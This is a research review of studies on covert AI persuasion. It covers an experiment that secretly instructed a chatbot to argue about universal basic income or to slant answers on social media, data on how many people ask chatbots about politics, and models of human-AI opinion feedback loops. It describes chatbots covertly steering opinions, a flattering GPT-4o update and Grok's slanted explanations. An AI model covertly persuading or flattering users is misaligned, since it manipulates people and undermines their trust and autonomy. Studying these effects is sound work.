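|---|---|---|---|
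| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly instructed to argue | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because a chatbot can bring it up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote UBI as a response to jobs lost to AI.

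The chatbot's hidden instruction was to oppose each participant's view on universal basic income (UBI). When a conversation touched on work, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was to explain UBI and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was not to mention UBI. Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

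### Four in ten never met the argument

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the hidden group to see a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and conversation suggestions about money to its home page. They made these changes for all three groups, so the groups still differed only in the instruction. By the end, 60% of the hidden group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

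The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the hidden group's conversations. People in that group had about 65 conversations each, so they met a little over two mentions on average. If chance had spread those mentions evenly over all conversations, about 89% of people would have met at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.034)^65 = 0.89

The actual figure was 60%, so some users saw several mentions and others saw none. Users who saw several presumably talked more, or talked more about money.

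Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to change users' views through passing remarks. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but the war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, or one conversation in 2,500.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

The researchers measured opinions with three questions about UBI and a guaranteed income. They also treated one of the questions, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote and counted neutral answers as votes against.

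| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on the imaginary ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The lower end of the interval for hidden persuasion touches zero. The effect counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a shift in the intended direction. In a two-sided test, it would be borderline. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect, and the interval for the one-point shift on the ballot question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The hidden instruction may therefore have had no effect, but the data do rule out one close to that of the open conversation.

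The models were able to change people's opinions. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about universal basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The average of 0.034 SD includes the 40% of people who never met the argument. Dividing by the share who did gives the effect per exposed person:

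0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people whose chatbot never mentioned UBI, and that the unmodified chatbots did not make the same arguments. The second assumption is safe, since fewer than 1% of people in the other groups saw an argument for the side they would have been assigned.

Some of the mentions were too hedged to persuade anyone, so Velez and colleagues counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. Being in the hidden group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives a slightly higher estimate of 0.068 SD per person.

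That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction, and reaching everyone would only have doubled the hidden instruction's effect. The remaining fivefold difference most likely comes from how little the chatbot said about UBI. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden group, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

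Timing probably explains some of the rest. The open group answered the questions minutes after the conversation, while people in the hidden group might have last seen an argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 SD. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small.

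The researchers also tested whether more exposure meant more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. An average of 1.2 persuasive conversations per person produced a shift of 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. The two groups differed by roughly one conversation, so the expected difference between them was also about 0.03 SD. That is too small for the test to detect reliably, so the result leaves open whether repeated exposure adds up.

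### A hidden slant on a subject people did discuss

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a side test that gets less attention in their paper but more closely resembles getting a slanted answer from a chatbot. In July they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence. For the other half, they instructed it to give a balanced account.

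The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference had fallen to 0.101 SD, and over the following weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. By the end of September, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the shift came from two statements, that too much social media harms young people and that scientists agree it is harmful. Agreement with the second statement was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Some users had apparently changed their view of what scientists think, and this change lasted longer than the change in their general opinion.

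The researchers did not register this test in advance, and participants discussed social media because that was their assigned task that week. But comparing the slanted chatbot with a balanced one isolates the effect of the slant better than the UBI experiment did, where the researchers compared the open conversation with a chat about autumn. The effect was about five times as large as that of the hidden remarks about UBI. A concealed instruction can evidently shift opinions by a moderate amount when users discuss the subject, so it is important to know how many do.

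### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study, that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day. But in a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, as Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

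The highest estimate, 40%, comes from a poll by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, which CITP cites. Polls differ on several points that could explain the gap:

- **How often counts.** In August 2025, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. A headline could truthfully put the total at 9% or 25%.
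- **What counts as politics.** Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. That includes questions that have nothing to do with an election.
- **Whether people have done it or plan to.** In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, as *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports.
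- **What counts as AI.** Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A question about "AI" may pick up some of that reading, while a question about chatbots should not.

The 8% is the better guide for a hidden instruction in a chatbot, since it measures active use during a campaign. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that about three quarters of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults. Use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%).

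Companies' own records don't depend on what people remember or admit. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, used data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the share of conversations about politics was about 20% higher than it otherwise would have been.

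Velez and colleagues quote newer figures from Anthropic, which analysed 250,000 conversations from the last week of September. Elections and voting made up 0.51% of them, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%, or about 25. Conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%. Only 6% of American adults use Claude, and they are probably an unusual group. But the share of conversations about elections was similar in the experiment, where about 0.7% concerned the midterms.

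A tiny share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has 65 conversations in eight weeks, each with a 0.5% chance of being about an election, has a 28% chance of having at least one about an election. The true figure is lower because keen users have more than their share of the conversations. Pew found that 15% of chatbot users were looking for election information.

Some voters rely heavily on chatbots' answers. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, where they would have few other sources to check a slanted answer against.

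### From one conversation to an electorate

A large effect on a few people becomes a small average over everyone:

average shift = share who have the conversation × shift among those who have it

The table applies this to the two stronger effects in the experiment.

| Share of adults who have the conversation | If it shifts them by 0.36 SD | If it shifts them by 0.168 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (want help choosing a candidate) | 0.011 SD | 0.005 SD |
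| 8% (use chatbots for election information) | 0.029 SD | 0.013 SD |
| 40% (highest estimate) | 0.144 SD | 0.067 SD |
| Everyone | 0.36 SD | 0.168 SD |

If 8% of adults each had an openly persuasive conversation, the average view among adults would shift about as far as eight weeks of hidden remarks shifted the participants' views. The two would feel very different to the people involved, because nearly all of the change from the open conversations would happen in that 8%.

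These figures are generous to the persuader. They assume that every chatbot argues the same side, that each person discusses the targeted question, and that nothing fades before election day. A single company reaches fewer people. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 8% use Grok. If 15% of each chatbot's users ask about an election, and a conversation shifts support by the 21 points measured for UBI, then:

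ChatGPT: 0.44 × 0.15 × 21 = 1.4 points

Grok: 0.08 × 0.15 × 21 = 0.25 points

Even these figures are probably too high. Participants encountered arguments against their existing views, so everyone in the open group could shift toward the opposing view. A company promoting one side would waste much of its effort on people who already agreed. If those people made up half of the total, the figures would fall to about 0.7 and 0.13 points.

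### Objections to the experiment

The main experiment tested one policy in one country. Three quarters of the participants lived in California, and registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one. Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so they predict smaller effects for polarised issues. The prediction is reasonable, but their data cannot be used to test it or to determine what would happen in a country where people have fewer other sources of news.

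The participants were also paid, which probably increased their exposure because they needed ten conversations a week to earn the money. An ordinary user might see fewer arguments. But someone chatting for $4 may read the replies less carefully, and four weeks is a short time to come to trust an assistant. The results allow a partial check on whether trust matters. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but chance could easily explain the difference.

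A company could also argue more forcefully than one or two sentences allow, or build the slant into the model through post-training. The researchers reply that users would notice and leave. They have some evidence that users would notice. People in the hidden group rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did, and people who had the open conversation rated theirs 1.28 SD more biased than those who chatted about autumn. The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The hidden group said they were less inclined to keep using the chatbot (by 0.11 SD), but they did not measurably use it less during the eight weeks, when they had a financial reason to stay.

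The biggest gap concerns people who ask a political question because they want the answer. The UBI experiment mostly tested unrequested remarks. The social media test suggests that slanted answers persuade more, though the researchers had assigned the subject. The experiment doesn't show whether people who bring up politics themselves are harder or easier to persuade. They could be harder to persuade because they tend to be politically engaged and to have firmer views, or easier if they ask about a county race they know nothing about.

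The experiment provides even less evidence about censorship. The social media instruction combined omitting harms with arguing a case, so the effect of omission alone is unknown. No group received a chatbot that refused to discuss a subject. The result therefore offers little reassurance about people whose only convenient source is a model that won't describe the events of 1989.

Finally, small shifts can matter. If support for a proposal rises by one percentage point, opposition falls by one, and the margin changes by two. A hidden instruction with that effect on the 44% of adults who use ChatGPT would change the national margin by about 0.9 points, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could decide a close election. But the one-point estimate could easily be due to chance, and the calculation again assumes that every user starts out on the other side.

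A company might instead tilt its chatbot slightly to the left or right on everything. This would give it many more opportunities to influence users, since conversations that touch on politics, policy or social issues are about 11 times as common as those about elections. The researchers answer that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to catch it, which is true if someone compares enough answers over time. An experiment on a single policy can't test whether many small shifts on separate issues would combine to change someone's vote. Testing that would mean giving people chatbots with a general political lean for months and then asking how they voted.

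## Arguments and simulations about long-run effects on society

Hidden persuasion had little effect over eight weeks, but some researchers think such experiments miss the main danger, which is slow change over many years across a population that shares a few models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design, since its participants had five short conversations in one session, while real users might have hundreds over months or years.

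The argument needs a way for small effects to grow.

### How small effects could add up

Repeated persuasion could build up in one person if it fades slowly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days. In the social media test from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If someone had such a conversation every three weeks, and each had the same initial effect of 0.168 SD, the total would level off at 0.168 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.42 SD. The total would probably be lower in practice, because later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard.

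Small effects could also grow from one model to the next. People who use a model adopt some of its views and express them in posts and articles. Developers then collect this text to train the next model, which learns those views again from what looks like independent human writing.

Web search could create this feedback loop without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and builds an article on the list. A chatbot that later finds the article is retrieving a model's answer. Software that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, because a person wrote it.

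### When the loop amplifies a bias

A simple rule shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100 and people would average 50 if no model influenced them. In each round:

people's opinion = (1 − w) × 50 + w × model's position

next model's position = people's opinion + b

Here w is the weight people give the model, and b is the bias that training or the company adds to each new model. If only the first model gets this bias, the bias's effect shrinks with every round. If every model gets the same bias, the shift in people's opinion settles at b × w / (1 − w).

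| Weight on the model (w) | Shift after five rounds if only the first model is biased by 2 points | Long-run shift if every model adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 18 |

The loop makes the shift larger than the added bias only when w is above one half. Nobody has measured w for politics. Measuring it would be hard because a newspaper article written with a chatbot's help is not fully independent of the model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar objection to a related theory, in which AI erodes shared knowledge by replacing the human effort that produces it. The theory's main result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which its authors did not measure.

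### What the mathematics implies

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, derive a similar result for an AI that rewrites people's posts before others read them. Each person gives weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what they read. The AI keeps a share m of each post's position and pulls the rest towards a position of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by the AI's one-off bias multiplied by:

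(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With m at 0.9, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the multiplier from 1.9 to 0.6, so stubborn people dampen the bias.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the feedback loop between people and AI will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. Lock-in means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making measurements, tells the AI their current estimate and hears the AI's estimate in return. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence again in each round. Their confidence can then grow faster than their real evidence, and early errors persist.

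The outcome depends on the number of people (N − 1), the AI's trust in each person (λ₁) and each person's trust in the AI (λ₂). If (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth. Otherwise, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

With millions of users, almost any trust would be enough if the AI's total trust in its users grew with their number. If a developer instead gives all users together a fixed weight L, each person gets L / (N − 1), and the condition becomes L × λ₂ > 1, regardless of the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount each individual more as a group grows.

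In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI that learns from beliefs it has already influenced makes a society's eventual consensus more or less accurate. They find that a developer can weight the training data to improve accuracy across a range of plausible societies if the AI updates slowly, but that practically no weighting achieves this if it updates too fast.

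In a version of the theory with two groups, the larger making up 67% of the population, the AI always reduces accuracy if more than 80% of the training weight goes to the larger group. Several local AIs, each trained on people who know its subject, improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject. People in this theory end up agreeing even without AI, so it can't show whether AI reduces the diversity of opinion.

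Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study diversity in writing style rather than opinions. They find that if everyone is equally drawn to one shared model, retraining it on their writing changes which style they converge towards, but makes them no more alike than leaving it fixed would. If each person gives half the weight to the shared model's style, variety (measured by squared distance) falls to a quarter of its original level. If each person instead uses a model that learns only from them, no variety is lost. The same algebra would work for opinions on a scale, but people may give up a phrase more easily than a political view.

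### What simulations add

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how Google's Gemma model changed the positions expressed in real posts when asked to improve the writing. They then simulated those changes spreading through a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. With 60% of users relying on the model, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The edits and the network were real, but the researchers assumed how people would respond to each other.

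Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano play people, with starting opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and sent back a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions had bunched near one extreme on all four topics. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

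The agreement is unsurprising, because the agents had instructions on how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence. The move to an extreme is harder to explain, since averaging balanced opinions should leave a group near the middle. This move may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano rewrites opinions more than how people change theirs.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) later tested such simulations in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, comparing six models with 391 British people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions too often, changed their views more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues started from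 real opinions, but after the first round their agents worked from opinions the agents had generated.

### What researchers have observed

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a person can pick up a bias from an AI and enlarge it. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

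Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network, always answering before they saw its response. The share of their answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% beforehand to 61% in the last block of trials. They had moved about three quarters of the way to the network's position. Under the simple rule above, that would be enough to amplify a bias. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow.

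The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

How people judge faces is a poor guide to how they form political views. The participants had no stake in the answer, nothing else to consult and only half a second to look, while voters have party loyalties, friends and the news. The network also had to choose one of two answers, whereas a chatbot can describe both sides.

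Another of their experiments comes closer to social beliefs. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects lasted, and they never retrained an AI on data from the newly biased people, so they observed only one cycle of the loop.

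Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations from a free ChatGPT site. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

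They call this early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the drops. Messages also show what people ask about, not what they believe, so a new version that was better at one kind of task might attract more requests of that kind without changing anyone's mind.

### Changing an assistant's manner

A company could also influence beliefs without adding a slanted claim. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) argue that people give more weight to a chatbot that seems warm, remembers them and agrees with them. In the simple rule, more warmth, memory or agreement would raise w instead of b. The company can change these settings for all users at once, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in the answers.

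Morrin and colleagues imagine a provider that makes its assistant more hopeful and consoling during a recession in one country. The change might reduce distress, but it might also calm anger that would have led to justified protest. If earlier training had treated anger about policing as unsafe, but not anger about taxes, the change would calm one kind of anger more than the other. Outsiders would struggle to separate its effect from everything else happening in the country, while the company could see how millions of conversations changed.

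Morrin and colleagues offer no new data, but they cite related cases. In 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o much more flattering, and they know of no published data on how this affected users. In an experiment by other researchers, short chats with an agreeable chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people tended to see that chatbot as unbiased. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted opinions even when accurate. By contrast, Morrin and colleagues cite studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which changes to the ranking of posts greatly altered what people saw but had modest short-term effects on their attitudes.

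Tsirtsis and colleagues found that one design choice changed the slant of Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. They used X's published instructions to recreate the button that asks Grok to explain a post, and tried it on 78 posts. For posts that favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's view and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most statements supported the post's view and 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically detectable.

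Morrin and colleagues want companies to assess such changes in advance, publish what they altered and monitor the results. Publishing the changes would at least give researchers a date to start looking for an effect.

### What works against the loop

Competition helps prevent a common drift in opinion if companies' models have different slants. Suppose half the population uses a model that adds 2 points and half uses one that subtracts 2, with w at 0.8. If both companies train on everyone's writing, the overall average stays at 50 and the two groups settle at 51.6 and 48.4. If each company trains only on its own users' writing, the average is still 50, but the population splits into groups at 58 and 42.

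Competing models may also lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families and found largely similar biases when the models edited posts, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers even to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that its test was too lenient, because it counted between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas as the same. Some similarity remained under their stricter test.

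Information that doesn't come from a model lowers w. Distrust of chatbots also lowers it, but can keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs when a chatbot is accurate. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories lost variety when groups of AI models rewrote them, but kept more of it when the groups included people. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers that don't depend on users' opinions, but this does little for questions of value.

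Personalisation keeps people from converging on one view, though the measured shift in ChatGPT towards users' own parties was small. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber to one person, who could still become locked into a false belief.

People's reading habits may be the strongest limit on the loop's effects. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in mass opinion will remain hard to produce. This is also a forecast, and the loop could still affect people indirectly, through friends and journalists who use chatbots.

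Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users. These experiments could show whether effects build up in individuals over a long period. They would be less useful for detecting the full feedback loop between users and models, because both groups' writing would help train the same next model. To test for that loop, a company would have to train separate models for separate populations, such as speakers of different languages, and follow them through several generations of models.
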